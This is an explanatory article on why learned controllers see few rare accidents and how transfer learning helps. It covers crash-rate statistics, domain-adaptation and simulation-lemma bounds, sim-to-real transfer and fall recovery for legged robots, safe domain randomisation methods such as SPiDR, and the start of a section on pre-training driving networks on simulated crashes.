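# Scarce data on rare accidents in learned control systems, and what transfer learning can supply

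## Why learned controllers see so few accidents, and what transfer learning is

A learned controller is a rule, called a policy in machine learning, that turns what a system senses into actions. It is learned from data or by trial and error, whereas older controllers were derived from an engineer's equations. Policies steer cars, keep legged robots upright, help run fusion experiments and calculate insulin doses. Almost all of this operation is uneventful. A crash, a fall or a sudden loss of the plasma is a rare safety-critical event, meaning one that seldom occurs in operation but can cause serious harm. The records a controller learns from therefore contain a lot of information about ordinary operation and very little about the events that matter most for safety.

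Transfer learning is one response. It uses data or a model from one setting, the source domain, to improve performance in another, the target domain, where data is scarce. For a controller, the target domain is the real system in the conditions of its actual use. The source may be a simulator, another machine, or the same machine in milder conditions. Whether transfer helps depends on how the two domains differ. For rare events, it is unusually hard to check whether transfer has helped, because checking requires the same accident data that is missing.

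### Two ways to train a controller

Imitation learning starts from recordings of a competent operator, usually a person. Each recorded moment pairs a situation with the action the operator took, and training adjusts the policy until its actions match. This works well where the recordings contain many examples. But in driving, a small error carries the car slightly off the recorded path, into a situation with fewer examples, where the next action is likely to be a little worse, so errors can accumulate. Competent operators also seldom get into trouble, so their recordings seldom show how to get out of it. Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024), in *CIMRL*, describe both problems in autonomous driving, along with the expense of collecting the recordings.

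A large set of driving data can still contain no accidents. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) describes a driving policy trained on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for American drivers. At that rate, 100,000 miles would contain about 0.2 crashes. When trained by imitation alone, the policy did well in the easy test scenarios that the recordings covered. Adding reinforcement learning cut failures by more than 38% in the hardest scenarios.

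In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to collect more reward in future. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) describes the usual formal model, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Rewards much further away than about 1/(1−γ) steps hardly count, so 1/(1−γ) serves as the effective horizon.

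Trial and error can discover recoveries that no operator ever recorded, but only by entering dangerous situations, and on a real machine each attempt may destroy the machine or kill someone. Even in a simulator, a penalty that occurs once in a million steps provides very little training signal. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rarity harms both methods of training for this reason.

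### Why the accidents are missing from the data

Accidents can be numerous in total and still very rare per hour or per mile. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. Americans drive so much that this comes to an estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death in about 91 million miles.

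Safety measures further reduce the number of recorded accidents. Test cars have usually carried trained operators who take control when a failure looks imminent. This prevents the harm, but the log then ends with a person braking, so it doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers later work out what the car would have done on its own and whether it would have crashed. That reconstruction is a small simulation and can be wrong in the same ways as other simulations. Automatic cut-outs have the same effect on the data from machines without an operator.

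Engineers also cannot deliberately cause all the accidents they need. They can stage a few collisions with dummies, but not thousands on public roads with other people present. Ordinary driving to gather experience also puts people at risk, though less so. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kalra (2017) compared self-driving cars to teenage drivers, who need experience to become good and endanger themselves and others while they get it.

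Accidents are also varied, so a hundred recorded crashes may be of a hundred different kinds, such as a burst tyre, a child between parked cars, a lorry shedding its load, or sun in a camera. Developers face what Liu and Feng call "seemingly endless" low-probability scenarios. Learning depends on the number of examples of each kind, which is often one or zero. Liu and Feng also point out that a learner needs data on near-misses as well as crashes, because near-misses show which actions avoided the harm.

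Finally, safety data becomes outdated. A new software version can remove an old failure and introduce another, so a failure rate measured on last year's version is a poor guide to this year's. Kalra and Paddock note that as the cars improve, verifying a change in their performance takes many millions of new miles. Recordings of how pedestrians behave stay useful for longer.

### How many trials a rare event takes

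Suppose a system runs for n independent trials without an accident, and each trial has an unknown probability p of one. The chance of so clean a record is (1−p)ⁿ. The conventional 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≤ 3/n, approximately.

If none of the 1,500 patients in a drug trial has a given side effect, the trial thus rules out, at 95% confidence, a rate above 1 in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, recommends this "rule of 3" to specialists but warns that it can make an unobserved effect look more common than it is. 3/n is an upper limit, and the true rate may be anywhere below it.

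Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. For zero deaths over that distance, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. The absence of deaths therefore could not show whether the cars were safer than human drivers or far deadlier.

The same rule can be used to calculate how far a fleet must drive to demonstrate its safety. Kalra and Paddock took the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. At the 2025 rate, the distance is 272 million miles. The required distance grows as human drivers become safer, so the rate of 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles that NHTSA (2026) projects for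 the first quarter of 2026 would raise it to about 303 million miles.

Real systems do have accidents, and then the task is to estimate a rate. In n trials the expected number of accidents is np, and chance makes the count vary by about √(np) either way. The relative error of the estimated rate is therefore about √(np)/np, that is

relative error ≈ 1/√(np).

The precision of an estimated accident rate depends on the number of accidents observed, not on how long they took to collect. Four accidents give the rate to within about 50%, and a hundred to within 10%. These margins are one standard error, and a 95% interval extends about twice as far on each side. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate.

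Comparing two rates is harder still. If a fleet really were 20% safer than human drivers, 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of showing it. An 80% chance takes 11 billion, and if the improvement were 5% the figure would be 215 billion. The same calculations for milder outcomes give much smaller numbers:

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
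|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, given no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. These times reflect conditions in 2016, when no known fleet had as many as 100 cars, but the distances still hold because they depend only on the rates.

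As the right-hand columns of the table show, a developer can learn a crash rate fairly soon. The developer could then infer the death rate from it, but only by assuming that the machine's crashes turn deadly as often as people's do. That assumption would fail for a machine that brakes well in traffic but misreads one rare situation at speed. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot supply the evidence. They proposed supplements including accelerated tests and simulation, both of which bring in evidence from outside normal use.

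### Four things to transfer

Engineers can move data from source to target by adding simulated crashes, or another machine's records, to the target's training set.

Engineers can instead transfer weights, the numbers inside a trained neural network. They first train the network on plentiful source data, then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a small amount of target data. They hope that much of what the network has learned, such as what a cyclist looks like or how a failing sensor drifts, holds in both domains, even where the correct action differs.

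Another candidate is a model of the dynamics, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It may consist of physical equations, a network fitted to data, or both. Engineers can train a policy inside the model, or use the model for planning, without running the real machine.

The last option is to transfer a finished policy. The transfer is zero-shot if the policy was trained without real data from the target domain. Sim-to-real transfer moves a policy from a simulator to a physical system. The differences between the two that make the policy behave differently are called the reality gap. Engineers often address this gap with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training so that one policy can work across many possible real-world conditions.

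These options differ in how much data from the target task can correct errors learned from the source. Fine-tuning on fifty real examples can correct some of the errors a policy learned from the simulator, provided the fifty include the relevant situations. A zero-shot policy gets no training on the target task, so its errors can't be corrected until it is in use. Any of the four options can also make performance on the target task worse than it would have been without the source, which is called negative transfer.

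### A bound for borrowed data

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out when a classifier trained in one domain can succeed in another. A classifier here is a rule h that gives each input one of two labels, such as "safe" and "about to crash". A domain consists of a distribution of inputs and a function that supplies the correct labels. Apart from a term for sampling error, their bound is

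target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

The two errors are the probabilities that h mislabels an input drawn from the target and from the source. The symbol d measures the distance between the domains for this learner. Any two rules the learner could have chosen disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between those fractions across all such pairs. The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single available rule achieves.

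To prove this, let h\* be the rule that achieves λ. On target inputs, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most ½d. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus ½d, plus the source and target errors of h\*, which sum to λ.

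A developer can estimate d without any labels by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it cannot separate them, the domains are close. λ cannot be estimated this way, because it includes an error on labelled target examples. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that a large λ can make adaptation fail even when the distance is zero. Suppose a car and a loaded lorry record exactly the same mix of speeds and gaps to the vehicle ahead. Some gaps that are safe for the car are too short for the lorry, so no rule based on speed and gap alone can work for both.

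Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a mixture, with weight α on the target error and 1−α on the source error. The weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1−α)(½d + λ). More source data does not reduce this bias, which the developer accepts in exchange for less random error than the small target sample alone would give. The best α depends on the distance and on both sample sizes. Putting too much weight on a distant source is likely to cause negative transfer.

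The bound concerns average error, which is a serious limitation for rare events. If one input in a million precedes an accident, a rule that always outputs "safe" has a target error of one in a million and is useless. For the bound to be informative about accidents, its whole right-hand side would have to fall well below one in a million. The omitted sampling term, which comes from estimating d on a finite number of unlabelled inputs, needs about 10¹⁵ inputs from each domain just to fall to one in a million, even for the simplest kind of rule. One could apply the bound with both domains restricted to dangerous situations, but estimating d would then require a good sample of real dangerous situations.

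### The simulation lemma

Control adds a difficulty that classification lacks, since each action changes what comes next and errors accumulate. The standard result on this is the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V_real(s) − V_sim(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_P/(2(1−γ)²).

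V_real(s) is the value of a policy in the real system, meaning the average total discounted reward it collects from state s, and V_sim(s) is the value of the same policy in the simulator. ε_R is the largest error in the simulator's rewards. ε_P is the largest error in its transitions over all states, where the error in a state is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each next state. γ is the discount factor, as before.

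The square in the second term is the important part. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the formula multiplies a transition error by about half a million and a reward error by only a thousand. Lobel and Parr show that the formula exaggerates, because it lets the simulator misplace fresh probability at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. Their replacement,

1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_P/2)),

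is the best possible for given ε_R and ε_P. It never exceeds the highest possible value, 1/(1−γ).

Both versions rely on the worst state, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that developers can hardly ever measure an error over all states and actions. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that uses an average. With exact rewards, the gap in value is at most 2γ/(1−γ)² times the mean transition error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. This error is the total variation distance, half the sum of differences described above. A developer can estimate this average, but a rare event can have almost no effect on it.

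### A simulator that is wrong only in skids

Suppose a car's policy acts in discrete steps, and its simulator is exact except in skids. Skids occur once in 10,000 steps both on the road and in the simulator. A skid ends in a crash one time in 10 on the road, but only one time in 1,000 in the simulator, because the simulated tyres grip too well.

The simulator's total variation error is 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099 in a skid and zero everywhere else. The average over all steps is 0.099/10,000, or about 0.00001, so by the usual measure of accuracy the simulator is 99.999% right. But the true crash rate is one in 100,000 steps, and the simulated rate is one in 10 million, which is too low by a factor of 100.

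The failure occurs because the average error is nearly equal to the true crash rate. A small average error guarantees a small absolute error in the crash rate, but that error can still be as large as the rate itself. More simulation will not help. A billion simulated steps would produce about 100 crashes, enough to estimate the simulated rate to within 10%, but would not bring that rate closer to the true one.

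The problem is also hard to see in the policy's score. Suppose the car earns one point per step until it crashes and nothing afterwards, with γ = 0.999, so the highest possible value is 1,000 points. The policy is worth about 1,000 points in the simulator and about 990 on the road, a difference of 1%. The average form of the simulation lemma allows a gap of up to 20 points, so it is correct here and not very loose. The worst-case form, with ε_P = 0.198, allows a gap of nearly 99,000 points. Lobel and Parr's tight version allows 990 out of 1,000, which is hardly more useful.

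So far the policy has been fixed. Training makes matters worse, since it looks for whatever scores well in the simulator. Suppose that the policy above is a careful one that gives up a little speed and earns 0.98 points per step, while a fast policy earns the full point but skids once in 100 steps. The values come out as follows:

| Policy | Value in the simulator | Value on the road | Crashes on the road |
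|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 980 | 970 | 1 in 100,000 steps |
| Fast | 990 | 500 | 1 in 1,000 steps |

Training in the simulator selects the fast policy, which raises the crash rate on the road a hundredfold. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from such a choice is at most the sum of two evaluation errors, one for the policy that is truly best and one for the policy that looked best. Here the errors are about 10 and 490 points, so the bound is about 500, and the actual loss is 470. The simulator's average error also depends on the policy. It was 0.00001 under the careful policy and is 0.001 under the fast one, because the fast policy spends a hundred times as many steps in the one condition that the simulator models incorrectly.

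The arithmetic is invented, but several papers describe the mechanism. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) found in experiments that accurate next-step prediction does not always go with good control. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) notes that training may steer a policy towards the few states where an accurate model is wrong. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) raises the same problem with a model that is 99% accurate on average but fails on a single crucial transition. It proposes fitting the simulator to minimise the largest gap between real and simulated value that any policy can produce. In effect, an adversary searches for the policy that gains most from the simulator's errors, and the developer corrects the simulator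 where that policy goes. On continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

The correction still needs real data from those regions, though perhaps not much. In the example, 30 real skids would be enough to reveal the simulator's error. The simulator predicts an average of 0.03 crashes in 30 skids, but the real average is three, and the chance of seeing no crashes in 30 real skids is about 4%. Collecting 30 skids takes 300,000 steps in normal driving. It might take an afternoon on a flooded test track, but the track is also a source domain, and its skids may differ from those on the road.

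## Legged robots that learn about falls in simulation

Researchers can easily stage a real fall, unlike a real car crash. They can push a legged robot over, watch whether it gets up, and repeat the test the same afternoon. *A Survey* (2025), a review of robot learning from simulators, notes that falls can damage a humanoid's hardware or interrupt its work, but in a laboratory they seldom hurt anyone. Simulated falls do no physical damage. Partly for these reasons, sim-to-real transfer has worked best on legged robots.

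The physics of legged robots also helps, because they are largely stiff links joined by bearings, and the equations for such bodies are old and reliable. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. Its links closely resemble the ideal rigid bodies in those equations, but its motors are less ideal and had to be modeled separately.

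Learning on the real robot would be slow and destructive. Hwangbo and colleagues estimated that a complex skill usually takes weeks or months of continuous running to learn. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) doubted in *RMA* that an unprepared robot could collect even three to five minutes of walking data on rocky ground, because it would keep falling and damage itself.

### From simulated falls to a working policy

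Training starts with many simulated copies of the robot. In *ROOF*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to get up from beneath obstacles. They ran 4,096 copies at a time, so each simulated second gave 68 minutes of experience. A working robot rarely falls, but a simulated training episode can begin with the robot already on the floor, as about 70% did in the last stage of this training.

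The policy also needs a reward that leads towards the right behaviour. Kumar and colleagues rewarded forward speed up to 0.35 metres per second and subtracted penalties for wasted work, hard footfalls, jerky motion and slipping feet. With full penalties from the start, the robot learned to stay in place, because almost any movement lost it points. So they began with tiny penalties and raised them gradually.

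A reward given only at the end of a task can fail too. Lu and colleagues placed the simulated robot under a plate that it could lift but not push aside, so it usually had to work its way out sideways before standing. The robot got up in 88.5% of trials when they rewarded each bit of progress out from under the plate, compared with 18.9% without that reward.

ANYmal's motors were the hardest part to simulate. Each joint contains a motor, gears and a spring, and the software that drives it adds delays. Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the equations for this chain with a small neural network. The network computes the joint's torque from its speed and the gap between its commanded and actual positions, both taken at the current moment and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier.

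To collect training data for the network, the team made the robot's feet trace waves of varied size and frequency and disturbed the robot by hand. Recording each of the twelve joints 400 times a second produced more than a million samples in under four minutes. On movements produced by the finished walking policy, the network's average error was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for a model that assumed a perfect motor.

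The robot could not take a single step without falling when it used policies trained with either the perfect-motor model or a conventional motor model that the team had tuned for more than a week. The policy trained with the network ran for five minutes without a failure. A separate recovery policy righted the real robot from all nine fallen poses that the team tried, but only after they had relaxed its limits on joint speed.

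The four minutes of real data came from ordinary leg movements, yet they made simulated falls realistic enough to learn from. This worked because the simulator had modeled the motors' response to commands inaccurately, and that response is much the same whether the robot is upright or on its back.

Other errors remain, and developers use domain randomisation to cope with them. If ξ stands for one set of simulator settings and J_ξ(π) for the average discounted reward that policy π earns under them, training looks for the policy that maximises

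E_ξ[J_ξ(π)],

the average of J_ξ(π) over all the settings the developer draws. Hwangbo and colleagues used 30 versions of ANYmal, with masses varied by up to 15% and centres of mass by up to 2 centimetres. Kumar and colleagues varied the friction coefficient from 0.05 to 4.5, motor strength from 90% to 110%, and the load on a 12-kilogram robot from nothing to 6 kilograms. They drew new values every 2.5 seconds of walking, on average. Lu and colleagues also randomised the delay between a command and its execution.

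### Inferring what the robot cannot measure

A policy with no information about the floor must compromise between slippery and rough ones. Friction is a known number in the simulator but unknown on the real robot. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by training two policies in turn. The teacher received the exact shape of the terrain and the details of each foot's contact with it, which helped it learn quickly by reinforcement. The student then learned to imitate the teacher using only signals available on the real robot, from its joints and its motion sensor. A policy trained directly on those signals, without a teacher, did not learn to walk in any reasonable time.

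The student can do without the hidden information because it receives recent history, which contains indirect evidence about the ground. For example, a foot that hits a step stops early, and a foot on a wet board slides further than commanded.

Kumar and colleagues trained one network to compress 17 hidden settings, such as friction and load, into eight numbers, which the walking policy used to choose its actions. A second network then learned to estimate those numbers from the last half-second of movement. The simulator supplied the correct answers, so this was ordinary supervised learning. On the real robot, the second network updated its estimate ten times a second, whereas an earlier method had needed four to eight minutes of real trial runs to adapt.

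Smooth walking alone would have left the second network's training data without stumbles. The researchers therefore let the simulated robot walk using the network's own estimates, which were random at first. This produced many examples of bad movement, each paired with the correct values for the network to learn.

Both robots did well outdoors without further training. Lee and colleagues' controller drove two ANYmals through four 60-minute missions in an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, and it never failed. By the rule of three, four hours without a failure are still consistent with a rate as high as about one failure every 80 minutes. Kumar and colleagues' robot had no failures on sand, mud or tall grass, but it succeeded in only 70% of trials on stairs along a hiking trail and 80% on piles of cement and pebbles.

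### Falls and recoveries in 2025 and 2026

More recent work treats the fall itself as the task, often on humanoids, which have further to fall. Lu and colleagues give the most detailed real-world counts. Their robot succeeded if it stood up within 20 seconds and stayed up for three more:

| Situation | In simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 1,024 of 1,024 | 20 of 20 |
| One loose board | 98.6% | 10 of 13 |
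| Under a table | not simulated | 27 of 35 |
| Pile of timber | not simulated | 19 of 33 |
| Ladder under a board | not simulated | 7 of 29 |

Over all seven obstacle scenes, the robot got up in 95 of 150 attempts. The loose board gives the fairest comparison with simulation, because the simulator contained something very like it. The robot made only 13 attempts with the board, but the 95% interval for the real success rate, 50% to 92%, excludes the simulated rate. The reality gap was too small to notice in 20 trials on flat ground, but it was clear once the robot had to push against an object.

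The ladder caused a different kind of failure. As the robot pushed upwards, an arm could slip between two rungs, where a rung would hook the forearm. Training had included only single plates, and the robot has no sensors that could detect the ladder.

Practice with obstacles mattered. In the same simulator, two earlier get-up policies, HoST and HumanUP, stood up from flat ground in about 98% of trials. Under the plate that only lifts, their success rates fell to 60% and 34%. Neither had trained with anything overhead, so this comparison shows the value of simulating the right situation but is weak evidence about which learning method is better.

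*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) trained one policy to prevent falls, soften them and recover from them. It compared methods on a real robot, with ten trials per method on each terrain, and HoST did not consistently get the robot up across terrains. The new policy kept the robot upright after its motors lost all torque for half a second, and could get it up carrying a 2.7-kilogram load, even on a slippery floor.

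A robot may hit its head in a fall and still stand up again, so *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) marks recoveries that involved unsafe upper-body contact. It reports five real trials per setting. The policy switched on only after the robot had tilted 20 degrees, so that it faced a genuine fall. The manufacturer's controller stood the robot up only when it lay face-up on flat ground.

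In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a researcher pushed a G1 humanoid while it was stepping, and the team switched it to a policy trained to limit damage. The robot braced itself with its limbs in a triangle, as it had in simulation. Because people chose when to switch, the test did not show whether the robot could itself detect a fall in time.

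In all these counts, the researchers arranged the initial fall or push, so the counts measure how well a robot copes with a fall but not how often it would fall in a year of ordinary work.

### The price of randomisation

Suppose a robot has to run round a bend with a radius of 1 metre. Its feet slip if its speed exceeds √(μgr), where μ is the friction coefficient, g is 9.81 metres per second squared and r is the radius. Suppose also that the policy cannot measure friction and must never slip on any floor in its training range. It then has to take every bend at the speed that is safe on the most slippery of those floors:

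| Floor | Friction | Fastest safe speed | Policy trained on 0.2 to 0.8 | Policy trained on 0.05 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry concrete | 0.8 | 2.8 m/s | 1.4 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| Wet tile | 0.2 | 1.4 m/s | 1.4 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| Ice | 0.05 | 0.7 m/s | 1.4 m/s, slips | 0.7 m/s |

A policy trained on friction coefficients from 0.2 to 0.8 runs at half the possible speed on concrete and still falls on ice. Widening the range to include ice halves its speed on every surface. Kumar and colleagues describe this as trading optimality for robustness, and they use online adaptation to recover some of the lost performance. A robot that could estimate the friction of concrete to within 0.1 could safely run at 2.6 metres per second. But an estimator trained on the range from 0.2 to 0.8 has never encountered the friction of ice, which is 0.05. On ice it would probably output a value near 0.2, and the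 robot would slip.

Ordinary domain randomisation maximises average reward, so it does not guarantee safety even within the training range. Suppose 99% of the training floors are concrete and 1% are wet tile, and each run scores its speed in points. One policy runs at 2.8 everywhere and falls on every wet floor, while another runs safely at 1.4 everywhere. Training will select the faster policy unless the penalty for a fall exceeds about 137 points, roughly a hundred times the score of a cautious run.

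Robots sometimes cope with conditions outside their training range. Lee and colleagues trained only on rigid ground, yet their robot crossed mud, snow and running water. It also climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres while carrying 10 kilograms, a load they had never simulated. Mud probably affects the robot much as the training conditions did, since it makes feet slip and catch, and the policy had practised recovering from both, whereas a ladder rung around the forearm resembled nothing in Lu and colleagues' simulator. It is hard to tell in advance whether a new situation will resemble the training conditions.

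### SPiDR and disagreement between simulators

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, try to make a policy cautious only where the simulator is doubtful. They separate safety from reward. Each action has a cost, for example for a collision, and the policy must maximise reward while keeping its expected discounted cost below a limit d. A result related to the simulation lemma then bounds the cost on the real machine:

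real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1−γ)) × average D.

D is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, averaged over the simulators and the states that the policy visits in them. L measures how sharply future cost can change with a small change in state, and γ is the discount factor. A policy that meets the limit in simulation can therefore still exceed it in reality.

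Computing D requires real data, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead. At each step, several copies of the simulator with different randomised settings predict the next state, and the algorithm sums the variances of their predictions to get v. It then trains with the cost c + λv instead of c. The penalty λv would be small on a straight, level path, where the predictions would agree, and large in a sharp turn, where some copies would predict a slip and others would not. Eight copies were enough to keep the cost within the limit in three simulated tests, and they added little to the training time.

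As and colleagues prove that a policy that respects the limit under the penalised cost also respects it on the real system. The proof assumes that such a policy exists and that the penalty λv is at least as large as the true effect of the simulator's errors. The second assumption is doubtful because the penalty depends on how much the simulators' predictions differ, and an error they all share does not make them differ. In the earlier example, the car's simulated tyres grip too well in a skid. If a developer randomised the car's mass and motor but gave every copy the same tyres, the copies would make similar predictions about skids, and the penalty would be close to zero where it was needed.

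The researchers also ran each policy on hardware, five times on a remote-controlled race car and ten times on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. On both machines, plain domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it. SPiDR's caution did little to reduce its reward, since the two methods lost a similar amount in the move to the real Go1, and on the race car SPiDR scored better because the faster domain-randomisation policy overshot its target. An older robust method, RAMU, run with its default settings, followed its commands in only 12% of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all its trials without a fall.

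These results support SPiDR as a practical improvement on plain randomisation. They are weaker evidence about rare accidents, because the limit applies to average cost and there were few trials.

Other methods use a little real or realistic experience to correct the simulator's estimate of what is safe. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) trains a large collection of policies in simulation and chooses among them through real trials, skipping any policy whose predicted safety, minus a margin for uncertainty, falls below a set level. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) adds a controlled training stage between the simulator and the real world. In that stage, a backup policy takes over whenever a learned safety estimate predicts that the main policy's next action would lead to an unavoidable failure. The backup policy learns from near-failures, so its training does not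 depend on actual collisions.

### A safety theorem with conditions

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, combine caution with online adaptation. Like Kumar and colleagues' system, theirs summarises the environment in a short list of numbers, z, and it improves its estimate of z as real experience arrives. It also learns the distribution of possible costs for each action. At first it judges actions by the highest costs in that distribution. As its estimate of z improves, it becomes less cautious by giving more weight to ordinary outcomes.

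Their theorem says that the deployed policy keeps its expected cost within the limit if

Δ ≥ L·ε(N).

Δ is the reduction in expected cost from the extra caution. ε(N) is the expected error in z after N real observations, and L here measures how fast cost can change as z changes. The extra caution must reduce expected cost by at least as much as the remaining error in z could increase it.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

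- The real environment lies within the range of randomised simulators.
- Cost changes smoothly with z, with no sudden jumps.
- Training has produced a policy that meets the limit in simulation, given the estimate of z.
- Values of Δ, L and ε measured in simulation bound the real ones with a known probability.

The first assumption excludes the surprises that matter most, such as the ladder. The second fits falls poorly, because a small loss of friction can turn a stable step into a slip. A companion theorem guarantees that a suitable level of caution exists only once N exceeds some minimum, so it doesn't cover the first moments of operation, when the robot has the least information.

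Han and Feng used no hardware in these tests. They trained on 2,048 simulated environments and "deployed" in 64 new ones, some deliberately outside the training range. One task was to steer a small simulated robot to a goal past hazards, and the other was to control a car's speed behind a human driver:

| Method | Hazard task: cost (limit 10) | Hazard task: reward | Driving task: cost (limit 20) | Driving task: reward |
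|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 35.9 | 83 | 21.6 | 405 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Han and Feng | 8.9 | 50 | 16.8 | 365 |

SPiDR slightly exceeded the limit in the hazard task despite its theorem, which suggests that its penalty did not cover the simulator's errors there. Han and Feng's method stayed within both limits and earned more reward than SPiDR. Both safer methods earned much less reward than plain randomisation, especially in the hazard task.

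### When the best simulated policy does worst

A small robot with electric motors is a favourable case for this approach. In *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning*, Wiberg, Wallin and colleagues (2023) tried it on a six-wheeled forestry vehicle that weighs 31 tonnes fully loaded. Slow hydraulics drive the whole vehicle, including a suspension that can raise and lower each wheel. The team adjusted about 50 simulator settings by hand until the simulated vehicle responded like the real one, and measured delays of 0.2 to 0.7 seconds in the throttle and up to 0.5 seconds in the steering.

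They then compared four policies. Policy A trained without delays, sensor noise or any penalty for abrupt changes in its commands. Policy B trained with only the penalty, and policies C1 and C2 trained with all three. In simulation, A scored highest, even when the researchers added noise and delays to the test. On the real vehicle, its score dropped sharply. The policy had learned to switch its controls rapidly between extremes, which worked on simulated actuators but made it hard for the real hydraulic motors to build up and release pressure.

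Policies C1 and C2 performed almost as well on the real machine as in simulation. In three drives to a target 25 metres away, C2 arrived every time, C1 twice and B once. There is less evidence on A because a fault in the satellite positioning left usable data from only one of its drives. Still, the sound of the motors and the recorded commands fit the explanation.

The case resembles the earlier invented example of the fast and careful drivers, in which training favoured behaviour that the simulator modelled wrongly. The case also shows that adding noise and delays to a simulated test does not make it reliable, because a developer who had used such a test to rank the four policies would have chosen A.

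The researchers restricted the learned controller to half of the suspension's range and 30% of its speed so that the vehicle could not roll over. Even so, the real machine sometimes shook, and its motors pulsed audibly. No reward had penalised either problem, because all four policies had moved smoothly in simulation.

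## Driving networks pre-trained on simulated accidents

A walking robot can learn most of what it needs to know about the ground from its own joints, which a simulator imitates well. But a car that steers by camera must first recognise the danger in an image, and simulated streets do not look like real ones. One way to address this is to pre-train a network on simulated accidents and then fine-tune it on real driving data. Akhauri, Zheng and Lin (2020) tried an early, very literal version of this in *Enhanced Transfer Learning for Autonomous Driving with Systematic Accident Simulation*.

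### Accidents from a government list

They started from an NHTSA report that sorts crashes by what the vehicles were doing just beforehand. The team modelled 15 of the report's 37 situations. Eight took place at an intersection, such as running a red light, and seven on a straight two-lane road, such as drifting out of lane. They left rear-end collisions out of the experiment because their network had only a forward-facing dashboard camera.

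Each simulated run lasted 10 seconds and involved two cars, one driving properly with the camera on board and one driving dangerously. Six settings varied between runs: the car's mass, its speed, the fog, the braking force, and the length and sideways distance of a lane change. The team drew masses and speeds from published statistics and chose most of the other ranges by hand. The cars touched in 28.97% of about 1,000 runs. The team kept the near misses in the data too, because a careful driver also avoids those.

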